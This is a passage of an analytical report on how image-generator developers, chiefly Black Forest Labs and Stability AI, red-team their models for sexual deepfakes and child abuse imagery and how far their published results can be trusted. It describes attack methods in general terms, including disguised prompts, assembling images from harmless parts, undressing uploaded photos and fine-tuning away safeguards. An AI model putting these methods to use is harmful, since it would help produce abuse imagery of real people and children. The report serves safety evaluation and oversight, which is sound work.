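Microsoft has changed its procedures in ways that address some of Jones's criticisms, though it doesn't attribute the changes to him. In its 2026 report, Microsoft says it updated its whistleblower policy over the previous year to cover concerns about AI. It has written response plans for 13 kinds of incident. Its severity scale for AI vulnerabilities now covers harmful content as well as security flaws, which should make it harder to close a report like his on the grounds that no network is under attack.

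Microsoft's security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025 and opened full AI safety or security cases on more than 600 of them. It classed 13% of the cases, or about 80, as harm caused by AI and 28% as not a vulnerability. The company doesn't say how many of the cases involved images, how many came from its own employees, or whether any led it to withdraw a product.

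## Black Forest Labs: hiring a specialist testing firm

Black Forest Labs, the German company that makes the FLUX image models, has about 50 employees. That is too few to maintain a central red team like Microsoft's, which runs a hundred operations a year. Black Forest Labs evaluates its models itself and also hires outside firms to attack them before release.

A fault in a FLUX model can spread widely. When Black Forest Labs (2026) unveiled FLUX 3 in July, it named Adobe Photoshop and Picsart among the products that use its models. The company also publishes the weights of several models, which it cannot recall once people have downloaded them.

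### The vendor's case study

Alice, one of the hired firms, described its work in *Scaling Safety for Text-to-Image and Image-to-Image Generation Through Red Teaming* (2026), a case study written to advertise the firm. Alice is the new name of ActiveFence, an Israeli firm known for protecting users of social platforms. Bar (2026) announced the change on 14 January 2026 in *Why We Became Alice*. Calcalist's *ActiveFence rebrands as Alice, shifting focus to AI model security* (2026) confirms the change and dates the firm's founding to 2018.

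The case study is dated 6 October 2026, but the work it describes is older. *Scaling Safety for Text-to-Image and Image-to-Image Generation Through Red Teaming*, published under the firm's former name, ActiveFence, contains almost the same text, so the testing began before the firm was renamed in January. The case study is therefore poor evidence about FLUX 3, which came out half a year later.

According to Alice, the weaknesses were in early checkpoints, saved before Black Forest Labs had trained the model for safety. People who misused them could produce sexually explicit pictures, NCII and "inappropriate deepfakes", meaning realistic fake pictures of real people. The tests also covered child safety, but Alice doesn't list it among the weaknesses. The testers may have found no child safety weaknesses, or the two companies may have preferred not to publicize them.

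Alice's specialists wrote hundreds of prompts by hand, some for use with uploaded pictures. They worked in short rounds before major updates and launches. They agreed with Black Forest Labs on risk thresholds and prohibited content, so the developer had a say in what counted as a failure. Black Forest Labs then used the findings to retrain the model and tighten its policies and enforcement.

Alice gives no failure rate from before or after the retraining, so readers can't check its claim that the programme made the outputs safer. Manual testing also can't easily rule out a low failure rate. Even if the last round had consisted of 500 prompts and none had worked, the true rate for similar requests could still have been as high as 0.6%.

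In the older version of the page, ActiveFence stated in a box of key facts that critical risks surfaced in every round. Alice dropped that line, which was the closest thing to a result in the document, from the newer version. Alice also added a subtitle saying that the testing protects FLUX "across every model release", although the text below it still refers only to "a range of model releases".

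### The developer names a different firm

The wider claim is hard to reconcile with the developer's own account. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (February 2026) names a different firm, Cinder, as the outside tester of all five open-weight models in the FLUX.2 family and does not mention Alice.

Both accounts could be true. Alice may have tested earlier models, or the versions of FLUX.2 that customers can use only through Black Forest Labs' servers, or the same five models as a second opinion. But someone who read only the case study would probably think Alice ran the FLUX.2 tests.

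The cards for some earlier models fit the case study better, but they don't name the testers. NVIDIA, which offers the editing model FLUX.1 Kontext on its developer site, reproduces a statement in which Black Forest Labs says that third parties tested 21 checkpoints of two versions of the model, and then the final candidates for release. Testing that many is useful because a vendor that sees only one checkpoint can't tell whether later training has undone an earlier fix. For Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1-Krea-dev*, which works from text alone, outsiders tested checkpoints during development, while the company compared the release candidates with rival models.

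### How Cinder tested FLUX.2

Cinder tested early, intermediate and final checkpoints before each of the five releases. Black Forest Labs says the testers sometimes asked openly for forbidden images, and sometimes hid their purpose or tried to build the image from harmless parts. To test editing, they uploaded one or more photos and tried, among other things, to undress a clothed person, which is the most direct way to create non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

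People then labelled the results. For potential NCII they considered, among other things, whether the person in the picture was undressed and whether a viewer could still identify them from the prompt, the upload or general knowledge. For potential CSAM they looked at age, nudity and other sexual or abusive features, following legal definitions. They also noted how the model had avoided a bad result, for instance by ignoring the request or cropping the picture, so the developer could see the effects of its safety training.

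Black Forest Labs reports three results from roughly 3,800 prompts:

- Its five models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models.
- Safety training had cut the vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier checkpoints.
- The small [klein] models, which the company expects people to run most widely on their own computers, had the fewest.

All of these figures are relative. The company's chart shows each model's failure rate as a share of the highest rate, that of Hunyuan Image 3.0 from the Chinese firm Tencent. A model with a tenth of Hunyuan's rate would produce forbidden pictures for 6% of the prompts if Hunyuan did so for 60%, but for only 0.5% if Hunyuan did so for 5%. The reductions don't show the final rate either. A 77% cut from a starting rate of 50%, for example, would leave 11.5%, which is still too high to call safe.

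The chart already identifies the weakest model by name, so keeping offenders from finding it is not a valid reason to withhold absolute rates. Readers would need only one more number, Hunyuan's failure rate, to work out all the others.

The size of the test is also uncertain. *FLUX.2-dev*, Black Forest Labs' card for the largest of the five models, gives a total of about 2,800 prompts for the last outside test, "including a comparison" with rivals. The totals could mean that each model received every prompt or only a share of them. If eight models had split 3,800 prompts evenly, each would have received 475, and even a perfect score would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6%. If each had received all 3,800, that ceiling would drop to 0.08%. But the FLUX models did not get perfect scores, as the company refers to "residual vulnerabilities".

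The comparison with rivals also has weaknesses. Cinder had tested FLUX.2 in earlier rounds, and Black Forest Labs had retrained it on the findings, but the rivals had no such preparation. Black Forest Labs doesn't mention whether Cinder wrote new prompts for the final round. If it didn't, FLUX.2 had an advantage because it had already been retrained on results from the same prompts. Cinder was also working on Black Forest Labs' instructions when it tested the rivals.

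Cinder tested models that accept both text and pictures with both kinds of prompt, and the rest with only one, which may also have put FLUX.2 at a disadvantage. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of text prompts, but one can also edit photos and fails on 30% of edits. If its test is half text prompts and half edits, the editing model fails 20% of the time and looks twice as dangerous as the other, although the two are equally safe with text.

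Even with these gaps, this is one of the more useful disclosures from an image-model developer. OpenAI published absolute rates for Images 2.5 but did not list one for child sexual abuse or report using an outside tester. Black Forest Labs names its tester, covers both of the gravest harms, explains how people judged the images, and admits an important limitation, that the test could not measure what happens after someone retrains the model.

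### What the contracts have to settle

The contracts with Alice and Cinder are not public. Such a contract normally has to settle what the vendor will test, which version it will test and how many times, who may discuss the testing, what happens to illegal images, who owns the findings, and whether the vendor will return after problems are fixed. The table shows how much of this the companies have disclosed.

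| Term | Alice (ActiveFence) | Cinder |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Child safety, NCII and deepfakes, from text and uploaded pictures | CSAM and NCII, from text and uploaded pictures; the same tests on rival models |
| Model version | Early checkpoints; FLUX models not named | Early, intermediate and final checkpoints of five named models |
| Number of rounds | "A series"; number not public | Before each release; number not public |
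| Confidentiality | Not public | Not public |
| Illegal output | All outputs stored on Amazon's S3 service; procedure for illegal ones not public | Labelling criteria public; storage, reporting and deletion not public |
| Ownership of findings | Not public | Not public; the developer published the summary |
| Retests | Repeated cycles; no results | Relative improvement between checkpoints |
| Price | Not public | Not public |

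Alice does not explain its storage of outputs in enough detail. Keeping every picture lets the testers compare rounds and see whether an old fault has returned. But in a child-safety test, a picture may turn out to be illegal, and storing it adds to the legal risk the vendor already runs by trying to generate it. A careful contract specifies who must report the image, who can open the archive in the meantime, and when to delete the other pictures.

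Who owns the test prompts affects later rounds of testing. A developer that owns them can reuse them on its next model, though training on them would spoil them as a test. If the vendor keeps them, it can use what it learned from FLUX to test another client's model. That is good for the public, but Black Forest Labs might not want to pay for work that helps a competitor.

Black Forest Labs wrote the published summary of Cinder's tests. If Cinder thought the summary made the results look better than they were, a strict confidentiality agreement would prevent the firm from correcting it, and outsiders could not tell whether the firm's silence meant it agreed.

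The clause on retests matters because, without an outside retest, the public has only the developer's word that it fixed the faults a vendor found. The record is better for Black Forest Labs. Cinder tested the models before, during and after safety training, and the company says the last outside test of FLUX.2 [dev] was on the proposed release checkpoint, after that training had ended.

### Amazon and OpenAI also name outside firms

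Amazon is another client of Alice, formerly ActiveFence. ActiveFence advertised in a notice that Amazon had hired it to manually evaluate Nova Premier, a model that replies in text. Amazon's image generator is a separate model, Nova Canvas, so the notice is not evidence that the firm tested Amazon's images.

OpenAI is a closer comparison because it named Scale AI as a source of testers for GPT-4o's image generator. OpenAI turned its vendor's work into automated tests, which Black Forest Labs doesn't describe doing. But Black Forest Labs went further by having a vendor run the same attacks on other companies' models, so readers can at least compare FLUX with those models.

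### One test for many products

Mistral relied on Black Forest Labs for image generation and, according to Portnoff and Simpson, for tools to mark pictures as AI-generated. Their report links to the page for FLUX Kontext, presumably the model Mistral's users were getting. If so, the outside evidence about those users' pictures was the test of 21 checkpoints, which had unnamed testers and no published failure rate. Black Forest Labs is not among the eleven companies that report to Thorn, so it was not asked about that test under the scheme either.

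If ten companies build products on one model, they have good reason to share a single test. Having ten teams try to make the same abusive pictures would be wasteful, and unpleasant for the testers. The supplier, unlike its customers, can also retrain the model if it fails the test.

But customers don't all receive the same protection. According to the Kontext statement that NVIDIA carries, customers who used the commercial version through Black Forest Labs' servers got filters against CSAM and NCII from another company, Hive, and could not adjust or remove them. Customers who ran the open-weight version had to provide their own filters or manual review. A test of the model without filters therefore describes the worst case for customers using the servers, but could be close to the ordinary case for open-weight customers who neglect their filters.

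Black Forest Labs sometimes relies on one test for several products. In the card for FLUX.2 [dev], it gives the result of the last outside test for the [dev] checkpoint. It then says it approved both that model and FLUX.2 Pro, which it offers only through its servers, on the basis of these findings. Pro has more filters around it, so the decision may have been reasonable, but the card has no separate result for Pro.

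Black Forest Labs also depends on Mistral. Dr. Web's *FLUX.2* explains that FLUX.2 contains a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), which supplies its general knowledge and grasp of context. If FLUX.2 failed to recognise that a request was abusive, the cause might lie in Mistral's component, in the image model that Black Forest Labs trained around it, or in the filters of whichever company sold the combined model. None of these companies could find every such fault by testing only its own part.

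Customers need to know when a test has gone out of date. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (3 December 2026) presents a tool that lets users brush over part of a picture and describe what should replace it, and demonstrates it by changing a hiker's hat and jacket. Precise control over a person's clothing is as useful to somebody making NCII as it is to shops, and the FLUX.2 results can't show how well the new tool resists such requests. Customers would be wise to ask, in their contracts with a supplier, for the results for the exact version they use, notice of any change to it, and permission to see the testing firm's full findings. They won't be able to see the full findings if the supplier or the testing firm has promised the other to keep them secret.

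### Retesting and repair after the weights are public

Open weights make a model easier to check. A downloaded copy doesn't change, so earlier test results still apply to it, and researchers can repeat a lawful test without an account that the developer might close. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can change it at any time without telling anybody.

Faults are much harder to repair in an open model than in a hosted one. When a hosted model fails, the developer changes it once and every user gets the new version. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that it cannot fully withdraw the copies of an open model if someone finds a fault after release. It can publish an improved version, send takedown requests to websites that misuse its models and ban people from its own services, but anyone who prefers the faulty version can keep it. The page for FLUX.2 [dev] listed about 320,000 downloads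 in one month.

The number of variants to test also grows, because users can fine-tune an open model (train it further on a small set of new examples) or make an adapter, a small add-on file that changes what it draws. The page for FLUX.2 [dev] lists 65 adapters, 26 fine-tuned versions, 12 compressed copies and one merger with another model. Testing all 104 with 2,800 prompts each would take more than 290,000 prompts. The list includes only what people chose to publish there. Most of these variants are probably innocent, and an offender would have little reason to upload a harmful one.

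Cinder's evaluation could not directly measure how well the safeguards survive this kind of retraining. Black Forest Labs counts on the sites that share adapters to take down abusive ones. It also expects that removing the safeguards will take more skill, data and computing power than with other models, which is plausible but untested. Filtered training data gave open models no lasting protection in experiments by Creţu and colleagues. Suppressing concepts after training, as Black Forest Labs also does, may hold up better or worse. The company could test this lawfully by suppressing a harmless concept in the same way and recording how many images and hours it takes to restore it.

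This gap matters because the company encourages people to retrain its models. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-klein-base-4B*, the card for one of the smallest FLUX.2 models, calls the model ideal for fine-tuning. *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), which announced a newer open model in October, promises support for training adapters "from day one" and says the model will run on a graphics card with as little as 8 gigabytes of memory. These features are attractive to artists with modest computers, but they also make misuse easier, which the company hopes its safeguards will counteract.

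Licences fill part of the gap. Anyone who uses FLUX.2 [dev] must run filters or review the pictures by hand, and Black Forest Labs says it may check known users at random. For the smallest [klein] models, which have 4 billion parameters, it only encourages filters. The looser licence is defensible because these models failed least, but the testers counted failures on unmodified copies, and these are the models people are most likely to modify.

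Later tests with Cinder suggested that ordinary moderation, such as filtering prompts and pictures, could eliminate nearly all of the remaining vulnerabilities. That is encouraging for a company like Mistral, which has a product and a reputation to protect, but it offers no protection against someone who runs the model at home with the filters off. For open weights, the last test before release therefore matters more than any later one, and the contract should leave enough time before launch to act on a bad result. Alice, however, praises its own programme for helping the client meet "tight release deadlines".

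### The people who write the prompts and label the pictures

The FLUX tests depended on the judgement of the experts who wrote Alice's prompts and the people who labelled pictures in Cinder's evaluation. The two jobs are hard in different ways. Prompt writers have to think like abusers for hours, and when they succeed, they have caused a harmful picture to be made. Labellers see far more of these pictures and have less control over which one comes next.

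If each of 3,800 prompts produced one picture and a labeller spent 30 seconds on it, a single pass would take about 32 hours. One of Ofcom's interviewees said reviewers stop seeing clearly after about 20. Cinder tested several checkpoints of five models as well as the rivals, so the real workload was probably much larger, though a team could share it.

Contractors may find it harder than employees to cope with the distress that Kale et al. and Ahmad et al. warn of, because a person who needs the next assignment may hesitate to ask for a break. Neither Black Forest Labs nor Alice says in its account who employed the people on these projects, what they earned, how long their shifts were, or whether they could refuse a category of images and get counselling afterwards.

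A developer can write such protections into the contract and pay for them. It can limit daily exposure, require images to be shown small or in grey, and fund support that continues after the last round. Otherwise, a vendor that gives its staff proper breaks has to charge more and may lose the work to one that doesn't.

The developer has a selfish reason to care too, since exhausted people make mistakes. Overlooked failures always make the product look safer than it is. If labellers miss one in five, a model that fails on 5% of prompts will appear to fail on 4%. A classifier that screened out the worst pictures would spare people some of the exposure. But software would struggle to judge whether a viewer could still recognise the person in a picture, which was one of the questions Cinder's labellers had to answer.

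### What repeat business does to a vendor

A specialist firm knows things that a company of 50 people can't easily learn. TechIntelPro's *Alice Emerges as Safety Layer for AI and Social Platforms* (2026), which carries Alice's press release, lists Amazon, TikTok, Nvidia, Cohere and Black Forest Labs among Alice's customers, and says the firm has protected seven of the ten largest AI foundation models. Even allowing for salesmanship, this gives Alice a wide view of the industry. A trick that works on one client's model may well work on another's, and a firm that also watches social platforms may hear of it before the developer does.

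Alice is also less dependent on this one client than the invented firm Fenwick was on Larkmoor. It has raised $140 million, according to Calcalist, and could survive without Black Forest Labs. The pressure on it comes from the market as a whole, because few companies develop large models and a vendor known for embarrassing its clients would have trouble getting work from the others. Thorn's paid testing service faces the same problem, but researchers without a contract do not.

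This pressure probably changes during a project. Early on, a vendor pleases its client by finding faults, which are still easy to fix and show that the fee was well spent. ActiveFence readily advertised that it found critical risks in every round. A week before the launch, the same discovery may force the client to delay the release. An outsider should therefore trust a paid vendor's report that an early checkpoint was bad more than its assurance that the final one is good, even though the second claim is the one that matters to the public.

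In November 2026, Alice announced blunt results for a wider audience from its own benchmark, which ran 1,510 adversarial prompts on 14 image models. Half of the outputs were unsafe, and some models with high refusal rates still produced unsafe pictures. The benchmark is also an advertisement, because alarming results make developers want a tester. But it gives the number of prompts and the share that produced unsafe pictures, which the FLUX case study does not.

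Black Forest Labs has used at least one other firm, which could reduce the problem or make it worse. A second vendor can catch what the first one missed, and each knows the other may check its work. But a developer can also move its business to whichever firm is easier to satisfy. Nothing public suggests Black Forest Labs did so, though the company hasn't explained how it chose between the firms. It could remove most of the suspicion by committing to one vendor for several releases, so that a bad report doesn't endanger the next contract, and by letting that vendor publish the final failure rate itself.

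## Stability AI: proxy tests and how far they can be trusted

Stability AI, the company behind most versions of the Stable Diffusion image generator, publishes its models' weights, as Black Forest Labs does, but arranges its testing differently. Its Integrity team leads the testing with help from unnamed outside experts, and for one model the company brought in a British police unit. It also names the proxy test it uses for child abuse imagery, which Google, Meta and OpenAI don't do in their public accounts.

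### What Stability AI reports

Stability AI's transparency report for April 2024 to April 2025 covers its image, video, 3D and audio models. The Integrity team asked the models for adult nudity and adult sexual activity, not CSAM, and treated the results as an indicator of whether the models could produce CSAM. Stability AI says it tested all its models this way and found problems related to CSAM or CSEM in none of them. The company says that if testing reveals a harmful ability, it trains the model further to remove the concept before release.

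The 0% could mean that no model ever produced an adult sexual image, or that some did and the company retrained them and counted only the final versions. It could also mean that some released models still produce adult nudity, and the team decided that this alone was not a child-safety problem. In that case, Stability AI reported a pass for models that failed the proxy test. The company doesn't publish how it decides what counts as a problem, so readers can't rule this out.

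It doesn't give the number of models, prompts or images either, so readers can't work out a ceiling for the failure rate.

Two other reassuring figures in the report cover less than they seem to. Stability AI found no CSAM in its training data, but it checked only a subset, and only against lists of known images. It also sent just 13 reports to NCMEC and received no complaints from users about models that could make abuse images. The 13 reports concern only the company's own service, not downloaded copies of its models. Stability AI reported 178 million downloads of its models from the sharing site Hugging Face in a note to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Stability AI joins IWF’s mission to make internet a safer space* (2024).

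Stability AI promised in its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* to report every year from 2025. It does not appear to have published a report for the year to April 2026. In November 2026, its *Stable Safety* page still referred to an annual transparency report without giving a year. The company announced in 2026 that it had become a full member of the Tech Coalition, which gives it access to other companies' experience but gives the public no information about its tests.

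### What a police tester adds

Before releasing Stable Diffusion 3, Stability AI ran red teaming exercises with the Online CSEA (child sexual exploitation and abuse) Covert Intelligence Team (OCCIT), which it describes as a UK law enforcement unit. According to Stability AI, nobody managed to generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The wording suggests that the officers tried to generate the illegal material itself, which would make this one of very few direct tests of an image model on public record. But Stability AI doesn't say this explicitly, and the officers may have used proxies as well.

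Police officers know things that an Integrity team can't learn from adult prompts. British undercover officers who pursue child abusers online made more than 1,600 arrests in one year, according to Police Professional's *Undercover officers targeting child abusers online make more than 1,600 arrests*, and police chiefs planned to study the illegal use of AI and work more closely with industry. Officers who do this work see how offenders describe what they want and which tools they share, and can recognise when an output is illegal or would be useful to an offender. Creţu and colleagues admit that academic researchers don't know which features of an image matter to perpetrators, and suggest interviewing police officers to find out.

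A police unit also has no obvious reason to want the launch to go ahead because, unlike a paid vendor, it doesn't depend on the developer for its next contract.

There is almost no public information on the other questions about independence. OCCIT does not appear to have published its own account, so the only description of its test is a single sentence from the company whose model passed. That sentence omits the number of attempts, which affects how much the result can show. If officers had made 30 attempts and all had failed, the model's true rate of producing the material they sought could still be nearly 10%. The sentence also omits the number of officers, the length of the exercise, whether the model had filters, and whether the officers could upload pictures or alter the weights as an offender would.

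The unit could publish the number of attempts and the version it tested without revealing its methods. It is also unclear whether the unit could have stopped the release or told anyone if it had found a fault.

The report mentions no police test of any model except Stable Diffusion 3. In its principles, Stability AI promises to work with law enforcement "where possible", which lets it decide when to do so. For its other models, the assurance about child abuse imagery is therefore based on the adult prompts.

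### From adult images to a conclusion about children

Stability AI accepts in its principles that some models can combine adult sexual content with innocent depictions of children. The proxy test relies on the premise that a model must be able to draw both to depict child sexual abuse. Testers ask many times for adult sexual content, get none, and conclude that the model can't draw it and therefore can't combine it with pictures of children.

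The test is practical because adult sexual images are legal in many places, so a team can request thousands of them, look at the results and argue about borderline cases. The test is also cautious. A model that can draw adult nudity but has learned nothing about children would fail, even though it might be incapable of producing CSAM. A company that doesn't want its models to make pornography anyway loses little by being this strict.

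A developer that allows adult content can't use this test as a pass mark, because its model is meant to produce adult content and would fail. It would instead have to remove images of children from the training data and then test whether the model can still generate them.

Testers can use the proxy to estimate the success rate of illegal requests only if they assume how it compares with the success rate of legal ones. If 3,000 varied requests for adult sexual images all fail, the success rate for such requests is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. If requests for CSAM are no more likely to succeed, their rate is also below about 0.1%. If they are five times as likely to succeed, the upper limit rises to about 0.5%. The proxy's reliability depends on the ratio between the two rates, which most testers have no lawful way to measure.

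### Where the inference can break

A model that generates no sexual images in a test may still be able to generate them. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.1 removed pictures that scored high for sexual content from its training data, but Creţu and colleagues recount that other researchers later showed it could still generate sexually explicit images. When Stability AI finds a problem, it trains the finished model to forget the concept, but this is not dependable either. *Evaluation without Generation* cites several studies that found weaknesses in this kind of forgetting for open-weight models.

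The proxy is also a poor test for CSEM, because a model could refuse every request for adult nudity and still produce sexualised pictures of children that show neither nudity nor sexual activity. Stability AI nevertheless gives one figure, 0%, for CSAM and CSEM together.

The inference from proxy tests assumes that the model must supply every part of an image from what it has learned. That isn't true when a user uploads a photo to edit, and Stability AI doesn't say whether its tests included uploads.

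The largest gap opens after release, because a result applies to the file that the team tested, not to the versions that other people make from it. According to a Council of the EU paper drawing on research by an INTERPOL group, the people behind abuse-image models on the dark web mostly build on open models, including older versions of Stable Diffusion. The base model's inability to draw adult sexual content is an obstacle that these users, or someone who shares files with them, need to overcome only once.

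Stability AI isn't equally responsible for all of those versions. According to IEEE Spectrum, another company, Runway, created Stable Diffusion 1.5, while Stability AI paid for the computing power used to train it and released the later versions. A Stability AI spokesperson said the company neither released nor maintained version 1.5. But the company's "100% of models" figure doesn't make clear whether its team went back to older releases that people still download, and a perfect score for new models doesn't change the old ones.

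### An experiment with children in glasses

In December 2025, Creţu and colleagues used a harmless stand-in to measure how much protection a model gets from missing half of the combination. They filtered out children and left the other half in place, the opposite of Stability AI's approach. They chose children partly because "sexually explicit conduct" is so hard to define that a filter for it would be difficult to build. Stability AI may face this difficulty, because its approach depends on recognising sexual content.

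They define security as a game, an idea from cryptography. An adversary, who may first alter the model, submits a request, and the model draws a picture. The adversary wins if a judge decides that the picture has the features the adversary wanted.

Nobody can test every possible request, so the researchers judge a model by how long a given adversary would need to succeed. In their formula, *t*₁ is the time it takes to alter the model, *t*₂ is the time to make and judge one picture, and *Q* is the number of attempts that gives a 95% chance of at least one success. They consider the model secure against that adversary if *t*₁ + *t*₂ × *Q* exceeds some very long period, such as 20 years. A company that keeps its model on its own servers has to make *Q* enormous. A company that publishes the weights also has to make *t*₁ enormous, so that altering the model takes about as much effort as training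 a new one.

This is a demanding standard. If each attempt takes ten seconds, 20 years allows about 63 million attempts, so the success rate would have to be below roughly one in 21 million.

The researchers trained models from scratch on two public sets of captioned pictures, once with all the pictures and once after filtering. People recruited online then rated how confident they were that each picture showed the stand-in, a child wearing glasses. Even slight confidence counted as a success.

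| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures in the dataset | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Share of child pictures the filter caught | 93.9% | 87.3% |
| Child pictures left after filtering (estimate) | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Attempts needed with the filtered model | 9 to 12 | 7 to 9 |
| Extra attempts compared with an unfiltered model, once the filtered model had further training on child pictures | 1 | 0 |

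The filter removed about 27% of the pictures in each dataset, including many with no child in them. In the hand-labelled sample from CC3M, it wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures of people that did not show a child. A more accurate method existed for LAION-Face, but running it on the whole dataset would have taken an estimated 11,920 days.

An adversary who needs 12 attempts succeeds about 22% of the time, far more often than one in 21 million. Filtering did make the children in the pictures look older. Raters judged them to be about 15 on average, compared with seven or eight in pictures from the unfiltered models. That might put off some offenders, but a 15-year-old is still legally a child, and further training reversed much of the change. Filtering made no significant difference when the researchers adapted models to depict one particular child.

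They also examined what would happen with a perfect filter, using a Pokémon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained, so the model could not have seen it. No request produced the character. After further training on pictures of the character, the model drew it wearing glasses in about 85 of every 100 attempts, although none of the pictures had shown it with glasses.

This result bears directly on Stability AI's proxy. A tester who had asked the original model for the character would have got nothing and could have accurately reported a 0% success rate, but that rate would not have shown what users could do with the model.

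The researchers acknowledge that glasses are an imperfect stand-in. The test covers only pictures with faces and doesn't involve body poses. Adding glasses also changes a small part of a picture, so a model may manage it more easily than the combination the test stands in for, which could make filtering look weaker than it is. The Pokémon test has a similar weakness. Still, a harmless stand-in is more informative when a defence fails than when it holds. A developer has little basis for trusting filtering to stop abuse imagery if it can't stop a model from putting glasses on a child, but stopping the glasses wouldn't prove that it would also stop abuse imagery.

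### Looking inside the model

In April 2026, researchers from MIT, Boston University and Thorn described a way to audit models for child abuse imagery without generating any images. Their paper, *Evaluation without Generation*, calls the method Gaussian probing, after the type of random noise it uses. A WebWire press release, *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, announced the method on 13 July 2026.

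To examine an adapter, the researchers attach it to its base model and feed in random noise, with no written prompt. They record the activity in some of the model's inner layers at successive steps and never convert the result into a picture. They repeat this with fresh noise, usually hundreds of times, and average the recordings to get a fingerprint of how the adapter changes the model. A simple classifier, trained on the fingerprints of adapters whose purpose is known, then classifies new adapters as made for safe content, adult sexual content or CSAM.

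For the main test, authorised organisations gave the researchers a way to assess 126 adapters specialised for CSAM. The researchers never possessed these files and withhold details of the arrangement. They compared the adapters with around 1,000 others from Civitai. The last column below gives the upper limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence, assuming the adapters were a fair sample.

| Base model | CSAM adapters | Missed | Safe adapters wrongly flagged as CSAM | Highest plausible miss rate |
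|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 0 | Under 1% | 15% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 0 | Under 1% | 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 0 | 4.21% | 4% |

The FLUX test was cruder than the others. Computing and security constraints limited the researchers to four noise samples per adapter, compared with 512 for the other two models, which may explain the extra false alarms. The classifier also flagged a few per cent of the adult-content adapters as CSAM. The researchers point out that some of these may not be mistakes, because the adapters' makers could have trained them partly on abuse images.

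WebWire's release describes the method as 100 percent accurate at identifying these adapters. This is correct for the adapters in the test but omits false alarms, which matter on a large website. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 harmless adapters and 100 made for CSAM. At the FLUX false-alarm rate, the method would flag all 100 along with about 4,200 harmless ones, so only one flag in 43 would be right. At a 1% false-alarm rate, one in 11 would be right. Reviewers could not settle doubtful cases by generating pictures, so they would need other evidence. The researchers caution that their results do not amount to near-perfect detection in real use.

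The researchers also tried to fool the classifier. Adapters for adult content tend to differ from others in superficial ways that reflect how people train them, and a classifier can learn those differences instead of the content. When the researchers erased one such difference, the score of a simpler method that uses the adapter's raw numbers fell from 0.92 to 0.83, on a scale where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. Gaussian probing's score barely changed, going from 0.92 to 0.94. This was only one kind of manipulation, and the researchers ask others to report further weaknesses privately.

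An auditor needs the adapter, the weights of its base model and a moderately powerful computer, but no prompts, training data or permission from the developer. This removes one of the biggest obstacles to independent testing of open models. An auditor can't test a hosted model this way unless the company cooperates. The method also requires a trained classifier, and training one requires access to illegal adapters that only authorised organisations may hold. Thorn, which helped develop the method and may help platforms deploy it, is therefore likely to remain involved.

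The method's test is narrower than the press release suggests. In the release, Vinith Suriyakumar, the paper's lead author, says it lets platforms and police test whether a model "is capable of generating CSAM". The researchers tested only whether someone had specialised an adapter for that purpose by training it directly on such material. They did not assess base models, and they leave open whether the approach can work on them. They also exclude adapters that are harmless separately but harmful in combination. Gaussian probing therefore can't confirm or refute Stability AI's 0% figure, which covers only base models, but it could catch some altered versions of them.

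### A detector trained only on harmless files

*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a related method that doesn't run the model. The researchers extract from each layer of an adapter the direction in which it changes the model most strongly, then train a classifier on these directions. This works on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor, so a platform could screen every upload cheaply.

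Platforms have little else to rely on. The team surveyed 63,288 image adapters on a large hosting site and found detailed training records for only 21% of them. Uploaders also write their own descriptions and can lie in them.

The team never gave the classifier an illegal file. It trained harmless adapters on computer-generated faces of adults, youths and children, and used age as the proxy. On the same 0.5-to-1 scale, the classifier scored 0.993 at telling the age groups apart, compared with 0.967 for Gaussian probing. On a broader test with birds, textures and other subjects, Gaussian probing did slightly better, and combining the two methods worked better than either alone. When the team gave the age classifier 627 adapters unrelated to age, it didn't confidently assign any of them to an age group. The classifier still worked, though less accurately, on adapters that the team had built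 to hide their subject during ordinary use.

These are strong results for detecting children, but the method would presumably flag an adapter made for school portraits just as it would one made for abuse. A platform would need a second detector for sexual content, and Africa and colleagues state that success on harmless proxies doesn't guarantee success on adapters that combine sexual content with children. They also found two moderately effective ways to evade the method and sensibly keep the details secret.

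*Evaluation without Generation* includes the real target but only 126 examples of it, while the British team has far more adapters but none of the real target. An authorised body could run the British classifier on those 126 files. If it flagged nearly all of them as related to children, that would be direct evidence that a detector trained on lawful material also works on unlawful material.

### What a passed proxy test supports

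If a model passes a well-run proxy test, its developer can fairly claim that the tested version, with its safeguards, rarely or never produced adult sexual images for the kinds of request the team tried. This is also useful evidence about child abuse imagery, because a model that readily produces adult sexual content is more worrying than one that doesn't. The evidence is strongest for a hosted model, since users can't change the model file and the company can keep watching for misuse.

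Stability AI's proxy tests don't justify its claim that a model has no "CSAM and CSEM related issues". To support that claim, the tests would have to predict whether the model can produce illegal images, cover sexualised images without nudity, and remain valid after strangers have modified the weights. The company's only published evidence on any of these points is one sentence about a police test of one model.

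A better proxy test for open weights would include modifying them. Stability AI, like Black Forest Labs, could suppress a harmless concept and measure how easily modification brings it back, much as Creţu and colleagues did with the Pokémon character. If the concept returned within minutes, the developer would know before release that a pass on the unmodified file is weak evidence of how the model will behave once modified.

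Testers with legal authority could also check how reliable the proxy is by testing a range of models directly for CSAM, including some that passed the adult-content test and some that failed. Testing a single model, such as Stable Diffusion 3, can't show how often the two tests agree. If 20 models passed the proxy and all 20 also passed the direct test, the chance that the next passing model would fail the direct test would be below about 14%, with 95% confidence and assuming the models were typical. The testers would need to publish only the number of models and the number of disagreements, which wouldn't help an offender. Britain may be the best place to try this, because the UK AI Security Institute describes new legal powers for testing models there and a safety protocol it wrote with Thorn.

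## Grok: sexualised images after a new editing feature

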